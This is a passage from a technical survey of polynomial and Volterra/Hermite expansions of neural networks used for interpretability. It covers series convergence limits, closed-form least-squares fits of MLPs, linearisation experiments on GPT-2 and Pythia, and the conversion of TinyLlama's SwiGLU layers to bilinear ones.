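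They then used the ten fitted kernels to design disturbances that should strongly activate the network, and added them to ten digits, one kernel per image. Two more digits received disturbances based on random kernels. The disturbances from fitted kernels changed the classifier's answer more often. Twelve images are thin evidence, and the disturbances were large, spanning up to 55 percent of the range from black to white. Still, the experiment suggests that a linear kernel contains some usable information about a nonlinear network, even when it leaves much of the output unexplained.

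### Where the series breaks down

Swish, the activation function in SwiGLU layers, is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Its series around zero is

$$\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{4}-\frac{z^4}{48}+\frac{z^6}{480}-\frac{17z^8}{80640}+\dots$$

The table compares the function with its partial sums.

| $z$ | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
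| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.67 | 9.20 | −4.62 | 3.93 |

At $z=4$, every additional term of the swish series makes the error larger, even though swish is smooth there. This happens because the sigmoid's denominator, $1+e^{-z}$, is zero at the complex points $z=\pm\pi i$. A power series around zero converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, so the swish series diverges whenever $|z|>\pi$. The limit is also $\pi$ for the sigmoid and softplus, and $\pi/2$ for tanh. Ordinary training does not constrain pre-activations to these limits.

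GELU has no such point, and its series converges everywhere, but too slowly to help much in practice. At $z=4$, where the true value is 4.0, the partial sums of degree 2, 4 and 6 are about 8.4, −8.6 and 32. Getting within 0.01 takes a polynomial of degree more than forty, which is far too high for anyone to read.

ReLU fails differently. Its series is a straight line everywhere except at the kink, where it has none. Li and colleagues propose replacing it with the smooth function $\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. The series of this substitute is

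$$\frac{\ln 2}{\alpha}+\frac z2+\frac{\alpha z^2}{8}-\frac{\alpha^3z^4}{192}+\dots$$

and converges only for $|z|<\pi/\alpha$. The better the substitute, the larger its coefficients and the narrower the range in which they mean anything. At $\alpha=10$ the range ends at 0.31. The quadratic coefficient is $\alpha/8$, so its size reflects the researcher's choice of $\alpha$ as much as anything in the network. Max pooling and normalisation cause another problem, because their equivalent kernels change with the input. Li and colleagues left those "dynamic" kernels to future work.

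Depth shrinks the range of convergence further. If a number $x$ between −1 and 1 passes through tanh three times, each tanh receives an input well within its own limit of 1.57. But the series for the whole chain begins $x - x^3$ and converges only for $|x|$ below about 0.79. At $x=1$ the chain outputs 0.57. Truncating the series at degree 1 gives 1, and truncating at degree 3 gives 0, so including the cubic term increases the error.

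Evaluating three good polynomial approximations of tanh one after another would give accurate results in this example. The error arises when we multiply them out and discard the high-degree terms, which we must do to get a list of coefficients short enough to read. Morala and colleagues' constraint therefore limits the error of each activation but not that of the capped polynomial. It worked on their data because most pre-activations stayed much closer to zero than the constraint required. The same effect may have contributed to the harm the cubic terms did in the Covertype network.

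A researcher can move the expansion point to an input of interest, as jet expansions of transformers do, but the coefficients then describe the network only near that input. Fitting a polynomial by least squares spreads the error over a chosen set of inputs and avoids the question of convergence. The low-degree coefficients of a plain Taylor expansion support claims about inputs that keep every pre-activation small, which a researcher has to check by running inputs through the network.

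### Networks trained as Volterra filters

How much a network can do with low degrees is easier to see when it trains with them from the start. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *kVNN*, replaced the filters of convolutional networks with short Volterra series. Each filter computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{p}\sum_i \gamma_{r,i}\,(w_{r,i}\cdot x)^r$$

where $p$ is 2 or 3 and training sets the directions $w_{r,i}$ and the coefficients $\gamma_{r,i}$. The filter never stores a full coefficient tensor. For images, its quadratic part has a single direction, so its interaction matrix has rank one, and for video the rank is at most four.

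They trained these networks from scratch to recognise 101 kinds of human action in short video clips.

| Blocks per stream | Degree of each filter | Billions of operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16.0 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 28.1 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 19.9 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 35.2 | 92.7% |

The best of these beat the other lightweight models in the comparison, including some that were first trained on a much larger video collection. In a follow-up, *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, Yun, Krim and Bao (2026) replaced the convolutional layers of an image classifier that also uses attention. The modified classifier reached 81.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, compared with 81.3 percent for the original.

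So filters of degree 2 or 3 can replace conventional ones without loss, at least at this scale. The degrees in the table are for single filters, but degrees multiply across blocks, so five quadratic blocks can reach degree 32 and four cubic blocks degree 81. Adding a fifth quadratic block raised accuracy more than adding cubic terms to four blocks, and needed fewer operations. The networks may therefore depend on high-degree interactions built through depth, and these results give no reason to expect the first few terms of the whole network's expansion to classify videos well. They also don't show that a network trained with ReLU or swish has learned a low-degree function.

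### Redwood's attempt on language models

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to split small language models into terms of different order, but never published the work. Two of its researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, later described it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt wanted to know how models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this task because it accounts for a relatively large share of a model's errors, whereas interpretability researchers often pick behaviours they expect to be easy to explain.

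The first-order terms described how individual words affect the prediction, and second- and third-order terms adjusted the total of these effects. Greenblatt read a lot of web text to work out what each term did, and tried to simplify terms or set them to zero. He found many small heuristics. One gave more attention to a word if it was capitalised, and another effect partly offset this. MLPs added effects that he could not summarise. He called the result "a huge mess" and saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

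Shlegeris and Greenblatt give several reasons for dropping the approach. By the fifth order, the calculations had become very hard to run efficiently, and the team spent much of its effort on code. Greenblatt also doubted that such terms were the right level of description, although he didn't think they were clearly worse than the alternatives of the time. More generally, he came to distrust explanations that identify one mechanism without measuring how much of the behaviour it accounts for, because many smaller mechanisms may together matter more. He cautions that these conclusions come from work on small models, but he mostly doesn't expect larger ones to be easier.

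People who build polynomial networks can avoid much of the computation that full coefficient tensors would require. Yun and colleagues never write out a coefficient tensor, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute with tensors of very high degree by keeping them in factored form. Greenblatt's experience also supports designing models to be polynomial, since he made the most progress on custom language models of this kind.

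Proponents of these expansions reply that the number of terms depends on how one divides up the network. Greenblatt sorted terms by the words involved, so a single rule about a whole class of words would appear as many separate terms. Pearce and colleagues and Dooms and colleagues instead look for directions that combine many inputs, and they find that a few are enough in image classifiers. Morala and colleagues find that a few low-degree terms describe their networks, though those networks had at most 54 inputs.

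For language models, the disagreement is unresolved. Even in Pearce and colleagues' hand-picked negation circuit, two eigenvectors explain only about half the variance of one feature. Nobody in this line of work has reported explaining most of a behaviour as broad as the choice between "is" and "was" with few enough terms for a person to read.

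## The best-fitting polynomial over a distribution of inputs

A least-squares fit minimizes the average squared error over a distribution of inputs, whereas a Taylor expansion matches the function's derivatives at a single point. Miller and colleagues fit polynomials to a steep S-shaped curve, $x^{15}/(50^{15}+x^{15})$. A degree-3 fit follows the curve roughly over the chosen range, and a degree-9 fit follows it closely. The degree-3 and degree-9 Taylor polynomials around zero are both zero everywhere, because the curve's first nonzero derivative at zero is the fifteenth.

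Outside the chosen range, the degree-9 fit diverges abruptly from the function it approximates, and a different range would have given different coefficients. A fitted polynomial's coefficients therefore depend on both the network and the distribution of inputs. For most distributions, finding them requires running the network on many samples, but if the inputs are Gaussian, a researcher can compute them from the weights.

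### Hermite polynomials and the Wiener series

Over standard normal inputs, the best linear fit to the toy network $-1 - 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2$ absorbs the average of $3x_2^2$ into its constant. Moving that average there from the start gives

$$y = 2 - 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2 + 3(x_2^2-1)$$

Every term after the constant now averages zero and is uncorrelated with all the others. Dropping the last two terms therefore leaves the best linear fit, without changing the remaining coefficients. The terms' variances sum to the total, $4 + 4 + 36 + 18 = 62$, and the two dropped terms account for 54 of it, which explains the earlier FVU of 54/62.

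The expression $x^2-1$ is the second Hermite polynomial. The first five are

$$1,\quad z,\quad z^2-1,\quad z^3-3z,\quad z^4-6z^2+3$$

Write $\text{He}_k$ for the one of degree $k$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the inputs. If $z$ is standard normal, $\mathbb{E}[\text{He}_j(z)\,\text{He}_k(z)]$ is zero when $j\neq k$ and $k!$ when $j=k$. An activation function then has the expansion

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{k!}\,\text{He}_k(z),\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)\,\text{He}_k(z)]$$

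For $k\ge1$, the degree-$k$ term contributes $\mu_k^2/k!$ to the variance. Cutting the sum after degree $n$ gives the least-squares polynomial of degree $n$. With several inputs, the basis functions are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each input.

The Wiener series does the same for systems with memory. In the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener regrouped the Volterra series so that its terms are uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian white noise. For noise of unit variance, the second-degree term is

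$$\sum_{i,j}h_2(i,j)\,u(t-i)\,u(t-j)-\sum_i h_2(i,i)$$

where the second sum plays the role of the $-1$ in $x^2-1$. Franz and Schölkopf note that a truncated Wiener series has the smallest mean squared error of all Volterra series of the same degree. It also lets experimenters measure each kernel separately, by feeding noise into the system and averaging the product of its output with delayed copies of the noise. This typically takes tens of thousands of input-output pairs. They add a warning that applies to any fit of this kind: the error is small only on average, so the prediction for an improbable input may be drastically wrong.

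### Averaging the derivatives

Someone who has the weights can skip the noise. Stein's lemma states that for a vector $x$ of independent standard normal inputs and any reasonably well-behaved function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_j\,h(x)]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the Gaussian density is $-x$ times the density. *Single neuron computation* uses the same identity to analyse how neurons respond to noise.

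Applying the lemma to $h = x_k f$, and then again to the result, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k f]=\delta_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[f]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right]$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Moving the first term on the right to the left side gives the average product of $f$ with $x_jx_k-\delta_{jk}$, which is what least squares needs. For two different inputs, this average is the coefficient of $x_jx_k$. For a squared input, it has to be divided by 2, the variance of $x_j^2-1$. After splitting the coefficients of mixed products evenly as usual, both cases give

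$$Q=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f(x)\big]$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the Hessian. A Taylor expansion around zero uses half the Hessian at zero, while the least-squares fit uses half its average over the inputs. Similarly, the linear coefficients are the average gradient.

Now let $f$ be a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. Then

$$Q=\sum_i a_i\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma''(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big]\cdot w_iw_i^\top$$

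Each neuron contributes the outer product of its input weight vector with itself, multiplied by its output weight and half its mean curvature. Its pre-activation is a single normal variable with mean $b_i$ and variance $\|w_i\|^2$, so the mean curvature is a one-dimensional integral regardless of the number of inputs.

Unlike its Taylor expansion, the least-squares fit of a ReLU does contain interactions, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink. The mean curvature equals the probability density of the pre-activation at zero,

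$$\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{b}{\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For a neuron with input weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias, half of this is 0.199, and the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is $2\times0.199\times0.48=0.19$. The density shrinks quickly as the kink moves away from typical inputs, and *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) shows that neurons with high thresholds have little correlation with any low-degree polynomial.

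The formula extends to every degree. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, show that if the input weights have length one, the degree-$k$ Hermite tensor is

$$\sum_i a_i\,g_k(b_i)\;w_i\otimes\cdots\otimes w_i$$

with $k$ copies of $w_i$, where $g_k$ involves the Hermite polynomial of degree $k-2$. (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists the ReLU coefficients for pre-activations of any mean and variance.) The factor $g_k$ can be zero. A neuron with a bias of exactly 1 or −1 contributes nothing at degree 4, however large its output weight.

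Awasthi and colleagues also show that the tensors of several degrees together determine the network, up to some signs, if every output weight is nonzero and no two neurons have parallel input weights. The interaction matrix alone is not enough, because a matrix can be written as a sum of outer products in many ways. Two networks with different neurons can therefore have the same quadratic part but different higher-degree terms.

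### How much of a ReLU is quadratic

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) lists the first five Hermite coefficients of ReLU, $\mu_0$ to $\mu_4$, as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, $1/2$, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, $0$ and $-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For a neuron without a bias, the mean square of the output is $1/2$ and the variance is $1/2-1/(2\pi)\approx 0.341$.

| Degree | Share of variance | Running total |
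|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 96.7% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 99.2% |

The best quadratic fit is $0.199+0.5z+0.199z^2$. At $z=1$ it gives 0.90 instead of 1, and at $z=2$ it is almost exact. At $z=-4$, where the neuron is off, it gives 1.39 instead of 0. Such inputs are so rare under the normal distribution that they hardly affect the variance.

The fit's coefficients in ordinary powers also depend on the polynomial's degree. Allowing degree 4 raises the coefficient of $z^2$ from 0.199 to 0.299, and allowing degree 6 raises it to 0.374. The coefficient grows without limit as the degree increases, because the polynomial bends more sharply to follow the kink. In a Taylor expansion, by contrast, adding terms never changes the earlier ones. For a fitted polynomial, a statement such as "the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is 0.19" is therefore incomplete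 without the degree of the fit and the distribution of the inputs.

The same split holds, on average, for a whole layer with random weights. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) expands the average product of two ReLU outputs whose inputs have correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\dots$$

For two neurons whose input weights have length one, $\rho$ is the dot product of those weights, and the term in $\rho^k$ is the part that the neurons share at degree $k$. If the output weights are random, independent and zero on average, the products of different neurons cancel on average, leaving each neuron's own variance, which splits as in the table. A quadratic therefore explains about 96.7 percent of the variance of a typical wide, bias-free, untrained ReLU layer. This means a high quadratic $R^2$ (one minus the FVU) can come from the shape of the activation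 function alone.

Training can bring the figure down by making the low-degree parts of different neurons cancel. Two neurons with opposite input weights add up to $|z|$, which has no linear part, and a quadratic explains 87.6 percent of it. Three neurons can form a narrow bump,

$$\text{ReLU}(z+1)-2\,\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(z-1)$$

which is zero unless $z$ lies between −1 and 1. A quadratic explains only 42 percent of its variance, although each neuron without its bias would be almost perfectly quadratic.

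### Closed forms for whole layers

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, by Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg, turns these ideas into a method for trained networks with one hidden layer. To learn about the model while assuming as little as possible about its data, they fit the polynomial over a Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance. Of all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the maximum entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond them.

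The linear fit is ordinary regression of the network's output on its input, with exact integrals in place of samples. By Stein's lemma, the covariance of the inputs cancels, and the linear coefficients are

$$\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big]\,w_i$$

For ReLU, the average slope is the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron. These averages have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and can be computed by numerical integration for other activation functions.

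For quadratic fits, Belrose and Rigg treat every product of two inputs as an extra input to the regression. They then need averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,Y_1Y_2]$, where $X$ is a pre-activation, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are inputs, and all three are jointly Gaussian. They split each input into a part that $X$ predicts and a remainder, $Y_i=\alpha_i+\beta_iX+\epsilon_i$. For Gaussian variables the remainder is independent of $X$, so multiplying out gives

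$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)Y_1Y_2]=\beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X^2]+(\alpha_1\beta_2+\alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X]+\big(\alpha_1\alpha_2+\text{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

Each average on the right involves only one variable. The paper prints the last coefficient as the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\text{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$, but its own proof leads to the sum $\alpha_1\alpha_2+\text{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$. To check this, let $g$ be the constant 1, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the same standard normal variable, independent of $X$. The left side is then 1. All the $\alpha$'s and $\beta$'s are zero and the covariance is 1, so the sum gives 1 and the printed product gives 0. The general theorem also has an error in its sum over powers of $X$, which stops at $n-1$ for $n$ inputs and would leave out the $X^2$ term here. The sum in the proof correctly runs to $n$.

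The same averages cover gated linear units. In one case the result is especially simple. ReLU, GELU and Swish can each be split into $z/2$ plus an even function, one that has the same value at $z$ and $-z$. Suppose a gated unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$ has no biases and its Gaussian inputs have mean zero. The even part times $v\cdot x$ changes sign when $x$ does, so it is uncorrelated with every quadratic. The quadratic part of the best fit is therefore exactly

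$$\tfrac12\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$$

or half of the bilinear unit with the same weights. Reading such a layer as if it were bilinear gives the right interaction matrix, up to the factor of one half.

A quadratic fits a gated unit less well than an ordinary ReLU neuron. With a ReLU gate, standard normal inputs and perpendicular $w$ and $v$, linear terms account for 32 percent of the variance, quadratic terms for 50 percent and cubic terms for 16 percent. So the high $R^2$ of quadratics for plain ReLU layers doesn't extend to gated layers, which most current language models use. Belrose and Rigg derive the formulas for gated units but experiment only with a ReLU network.

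The method also extends to mixtures of Gaussians, which can describe data with several classes. The covariance between inputs and outputs is the average of the within-class covariances plus the covariance of the class means. This works well for linear fits, but quadratic fits are impractical even for small images. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit form 307,720 pairwise products, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, and the time to solve the resulting equations grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs.

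Standard normal inputs avoid this difficulty because the products are uncorrelated, which makes the matrix diagonal. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratic coefficients for standard normal inputs and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture, so the quadratic fits in their experiments are only partly in closed form. They expect the result to be close to the true optimum because the optimization problem has a single minimum.

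### Digits during and after training

The experiments use a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The input distribution for the fits is a mixture with one Gaussian per digit. Belrose and Rigg chose MNIST because samples from such a mixture are hard for people to distinguish from real digits.

They measured the FVU of both fits at many points during training. Both fits improved for the first few hundred steps. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear FVU began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic FVU stayed nearly constant. They call this a quadratic phase, in which the network learns to use pairwise statistics of the pixels. Their account agrees with other evidence that networks learn simple structure first. They had predicted that the quadratic fit would start to worsen later in training, but they don't report that it did.

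A second measure, the KL divergence between the network's class probabilities and each fit's, showed the same rise for the linear fit but not the early improvement. The finding that the network first becomes simpler therefore depends on the choice of measure.

At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. An untrained layer can reach a similar figure on standard normal inputs, so this result alone is weak evidence of what the network learned, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the inputs differ. The change during training is better evidence, because the activation function stayed the same while the linear fit got worse. Belrose and Rigg measured the FVU on samples from the mixture, so the 95 percent figure applies to synthetic digits, and patterns found only in real digits would not affect it.

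In pictures of the coefficients for the digit 3, the linear coefficients and the top eigenvector of the quadratic part looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps. After that, the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared in the eigenvector, so the final network's pictures show the digit less clearly than the earlier ones.

The last experiment tests whether the original ReLU network relies on the patterns in the linear fit's coefficients. These form a matrix of 784 pixels by ten classes, and its singular value decomposition gives ten pixel patterns, ranked by their effect on the scores. Belrose and Rigg removed the top patterns from every test image and ran the network on the results. Its accuracy fell below 50 percent when they removed the first four patterns and close to chance when they removed all ten, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy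 of the polynomial fits fell at almost the same rate.

Removing ten arbitrary directions out of 784 would normally do little damage, so the linear fit found directions that the network depends on. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the fits capture how the network behaves outside its training distribution. The experiment supports this only for inputs that lack something the network normally uses, not for inputs that contain an unusual extra pattern, such as a backdoor trigger. Belrose and Rigg also do not compare their directions with ones computed from the images alone, such as differences between average digits. Removing those might have done similar damage.

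The method covers a single hidden layer. That layer's outputs aren't Gaussian even if its inputs are, so the formulas don't apply exactly to the next layer. Belrose and Rigg see quadratics as the practical limit for models with thousands of dimensions, because writing out a higher-degree tensor takes too much memory. They add that their approach alone can do little if the best quadratic fits poorly. For inputs drawn from a single Gaussian, the factored form that Awasthi and colleagues use avoids the memory problem, because at each degree it needs only the weights and one number per neuron.

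### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The formulas can go wrong even when the function is quadratic. Suppose $x$ follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, so that it is never below −1 but has a long tail to the right. For $f(x)=x^2$, the average slope is zero, but the best linear fit has a slope of 2 because large positive values dominate, so Stein's lemma no longer holds. The classical noise method, which estimates each Hermite coefficient separately, also fails. It gives $1+2x+(x^2-1)=x^2+2x$, which has a linear term that $f$ lacks. The linear and quadratic Hermite polynomials are correlated under this distribution, so the method counts their shared part twice.

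*A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input* (Zabolotnii, 2026) derives how the size of this error in quadratic fits depends on the skewness of the inputs. For exponential inputs, the noise method has 32 times the expected squared error of a method built for the actual distribution. The remedy is to construct new orthogonal polynomials from the moments of the inputs. The analysis assumes independent inputs, but the activations inside a language model depend on each other.

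With enough samples, a researcher can fit the polynomial directly to a model's activations, without making assumptions about the distribution. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, did this for GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models with GELU layers. Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with its best linear approximation, fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better).

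| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Costliest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

(The tests of GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, where a linear replacement is catastrophic.) Many middle layers are therefore nearly linear for predicting ordinary text. But the rest of the network was intact in each test and could make up for some of what the replacement lost. The nonlinear part also matters a great deal for a small minority of tokens, which the average hides. Balogh could not predict these tokens from the words involved. A list of words that needed the full MLP in one set of texts had almost no predictive value in another.

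In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh looked at those difficult tokens. For each MLP in GPT-2 Small, he subtracted the best linear fit and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On the 10 percent of tokens with the largest remainder, the polynomials explained at most 6 percent of it in layer 9 and 26 percent in layer 11. By comparison, a quadratic alone would explain 88 percent of the remainder for a bias-free ReLU with normally distributed inputs. Grouping similar tokens and fitting each group separately helped only for paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45 percent.

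Balogh concludes that these layers work like switches, which smooth polynomials approximate badly. One neuron in layer 11 is active for 0.4 percent of the tokens that the MLP handles most linearly and 81 percent of those it handles least linearly. The poor fits may also be due to too little data. Balogh reduced the inputs to 50 dimensions, in which a full cubic has 23,426 coefficients, more than twice the 10,000 tokens in a tenth of the dataset. Polynomials of higher degree did worse in layer 9, which Balogh attributes to overfitting. The experiment shows that a well-fitting polynomial is hard to learn from this much data, but it is weaker evidence that none exists.

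Fitting to real activations has another drawback for safety work. Balogh reports condition numbers of ten million or more for the activations of these models, so they vary enormously in some directions and hardly at all in others. The data provide almost no information about the directions in which they hardly vary, and the fitted coefficients there depend mainly on the constant that keeps the calculation stable. A trigger that never appears in the sampled text may well act along such a direction. Coefficients computed from the weights are well defined in every direction, but they average the network's curvature over typical inputs, so they can also misrepresent its response to the trigger.

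## Expanding ordinary transformers

Most current language models contain SwiGLU layers, softmax attention and normalisation, none of which is a polynomial. The SwiGLU layer is the easiest to expand because it already contains a bilinear layer.

Each hidden unit computes $u\cdot\text{swish}(v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the inputs. The sigmoid inside swish equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(v/2)$, so

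$$u\cdot\text{swish}(v)=\frac{uv}{2}+u\cdot\frac v2\tanh\frac v2$$

The term $uv/2$ is half of a bilinear unit with the same weights. The other term has the factor $\frac v2\tanh\frac v2$, which is even in $v$ and behaves like $v^2/4$ when $|v|$ is small and like $|v|/2$ when $|v|$ is large.

| $v$ | $v/2$ | $\frac v2\tanh\frac v2$ | $\text{swish}(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2.00 | 1.93 | −0.07 |
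| −1 | −0.50 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 3.93 |

At $v=-4$ the gate is almost closed, but only because two large numbers cancel. Someone who read the bilinear part alone would wrongly conclude that the unit responds strongly there.

No polynomial of fixed low degree can approximate the missing part well at every scale. If $v$ ranges from $-R$ to $R$, the best quadratic approximation of $|v|/2$ has a maximum error of $R/16$, so doubling the range doubles the error. To keep the error constant, the degree must grow in proportion to $R$. A Taylor series around zero does no better, since the series for swish diverges when $|v|>\pi$.

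How much the bilinear term explains therefore depends on how large $v$ tends to be. If $u$ and $v$ are independent normal variables with mean zero, the shares are:

| Standard deviation of $v$ | Variance due to $uv/2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 51% |

The share falls towards 50 percent, the figure for a ReLU gate. The quadratic part of Belrose and Rigg's closed-form fit is exactly this bilinear term, and the linear part recovers some of the rest. In a trained model, $u$ and $v$ may be correlated and far from normally distributed, so these figures are only rough estimates.

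### Removing the gate from TinyLlama

Swish belongs to a family of functions, $\text{swish}_\beta(v)=v\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta v)$, in which the usual version has $\beta=1$. For any $\beta$,

$$u\cdot\text{swish}_\beta(v)=\frac{uv}{2}+u\cdot\frac v2\tanh\frac{\beta v}{2}$$

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the second term and leaves a bilinear layer. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a conventional language model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned the model on web text, either setting $\beta$ to zero at once or lowering it gradually, and both versions ended at the same loss.

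| Model | Loss on held-out web text |
|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 2.559 |
| Bilinear, 105 million tokens of fine-tuning | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, 500 million tokens of fine-tuning | 2.354 |
| Original, 105 million tokens of fine-tuning | 2.294 |

The bilinear versions beat the original only because they were fine-tuned on text from the same collection as the test text, while TinyLlama was originally trained on different data. The fair comparison is with the fine-tuned original in the last row. The bilinear model's perplexity is 17 percent higher than that model's after 105 million tokens and 6 percent higher after 500 million. At that point its loss was still falling, while the fine-tuned original had stopped improving. The conversion takes little additional training, since 500 million tokens is less than 0.02 percent of the original training.

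It is much less clear that conversion helps anyone inspect the original model. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it. A developer who deploys the converted model can read the weights it runs on, but an auditor who converts somebody else's model would be reading the weights of a similar but different model. A similar average loss is weak evidence that a rare behaviour survived the conversion unchanged. The converted TinyLlama also keeps its softmax attention and normalisation, so only its MLPs are quadratic.

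### A gate that stays close to linear

The signed quadratic shrink gate that Abohwo and Mosen tested on digits and clothes is a compromise between a bilinear layer and SwiGLU. In the form they used, it is

$$\sigma(v)=\frac{v-c\,\text{sgn}(v)}{1+\lambda|v|},\qquad \lambda=0.5,\quad c=0.01$$

where $\text{sgn}(v)$ is the sign of $v$. The gate is nearly the identity for small $v$ and levels off towards 2 or −2 for large $v$. It treats positive and negative inputs alike, apart from the sign, whereas swish passes one and blocks the other. This makes a big difference to how much the interaction matrix can explain. Under the same assumptions as above, with a standard deviation of 1, a suitably scaled bilinear unit accounts for about 97 percent of the variance of $u\cdot\sigma(v)$, compared with 70 percent for swish.

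Abohwo and Mosen also tried the gate in a four-layer transformer of width 128 trained on TinyStories. The final loss was 1.902 with both their gate and a ReLU gate, 1.904 with SwiGLU and 1.907 with a bilinear layer. The differences and the models are too small to show which gate is best, but the results suggest, as the bilinear results already did, that giving up the one-sided gate does little harm to performance.

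### One quadratic for each pattern of open gates

With a ReLU gate, each unit equals $uv$ when $v$ is positive and zero otherwise. The bilinear term $uv/2$ is the average of these two cases. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, points out that such a layer is piecewise quadratic. Within any region where the same gates are open, the output is exactly the sum of the open units' quadratics.

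A researcher can compute all the pieces from the weights, but needs the input to know which of them apply. In one dimension, $n$ units divide the line into at most $n+1$ intervals, so listing the quadratic for each is easy. A layer like TinyLlama's, with 5,632 hidden units and 2,048 inputs, can have far more pieces than anyone could list.

Queiruga used this picture to explain why gated layers work so well. A plain ReLU layer with one input approximates a curve with straight pieces, and he showed how to choose its weights so that the error falls as the inverse square of the number of units. In a gated layer, each piece can bend to match the curve's second derivative, and the error falls as the inverse cube. When he trained networks of up to 50 units on a smooth curve, he measured exponents of 2.13 and 3.08, close to the predicted 2 and 3. The advantage was smaller on real data, with exponents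 of 0.25 and 0.39 on measurements of aerofoil noise and 0.09 for both layers on Californian house prices. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, whose circuits may not be smooth enough to benefit.

A bilinear layer with one input computes a single quadratic however many units it has, so extra width doesn't help. The gated layer improves with width only because it switches between quadratics, and the bilinear term averages out this switching.

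### Replacing several MLPs at once

Balogh found that replacing a single MLP in GPT-2 or Pythia with a linear map often raises perplexity only slightly. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the MLP in any one of the middle layers, 7 to 15, raises perplexity by less than 4 percent, and the increase is larger towards both ends of the network. A few tokens account for most of the added loss. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median token's loss rose by only 0.003, but for one token in twenty it rose by 0.45 or more.

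Balogh trained a simple classifier for each layer to send each token through either the linear map or the full MLP. Across 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, the classifiers sent about 40 percent of tokens through the linear map, usually raising perplexity by less than 1 percent. They were only slightly better than chance at identifying which tokens needed the full MLP, but the method still worked because most mistakes were harmless.

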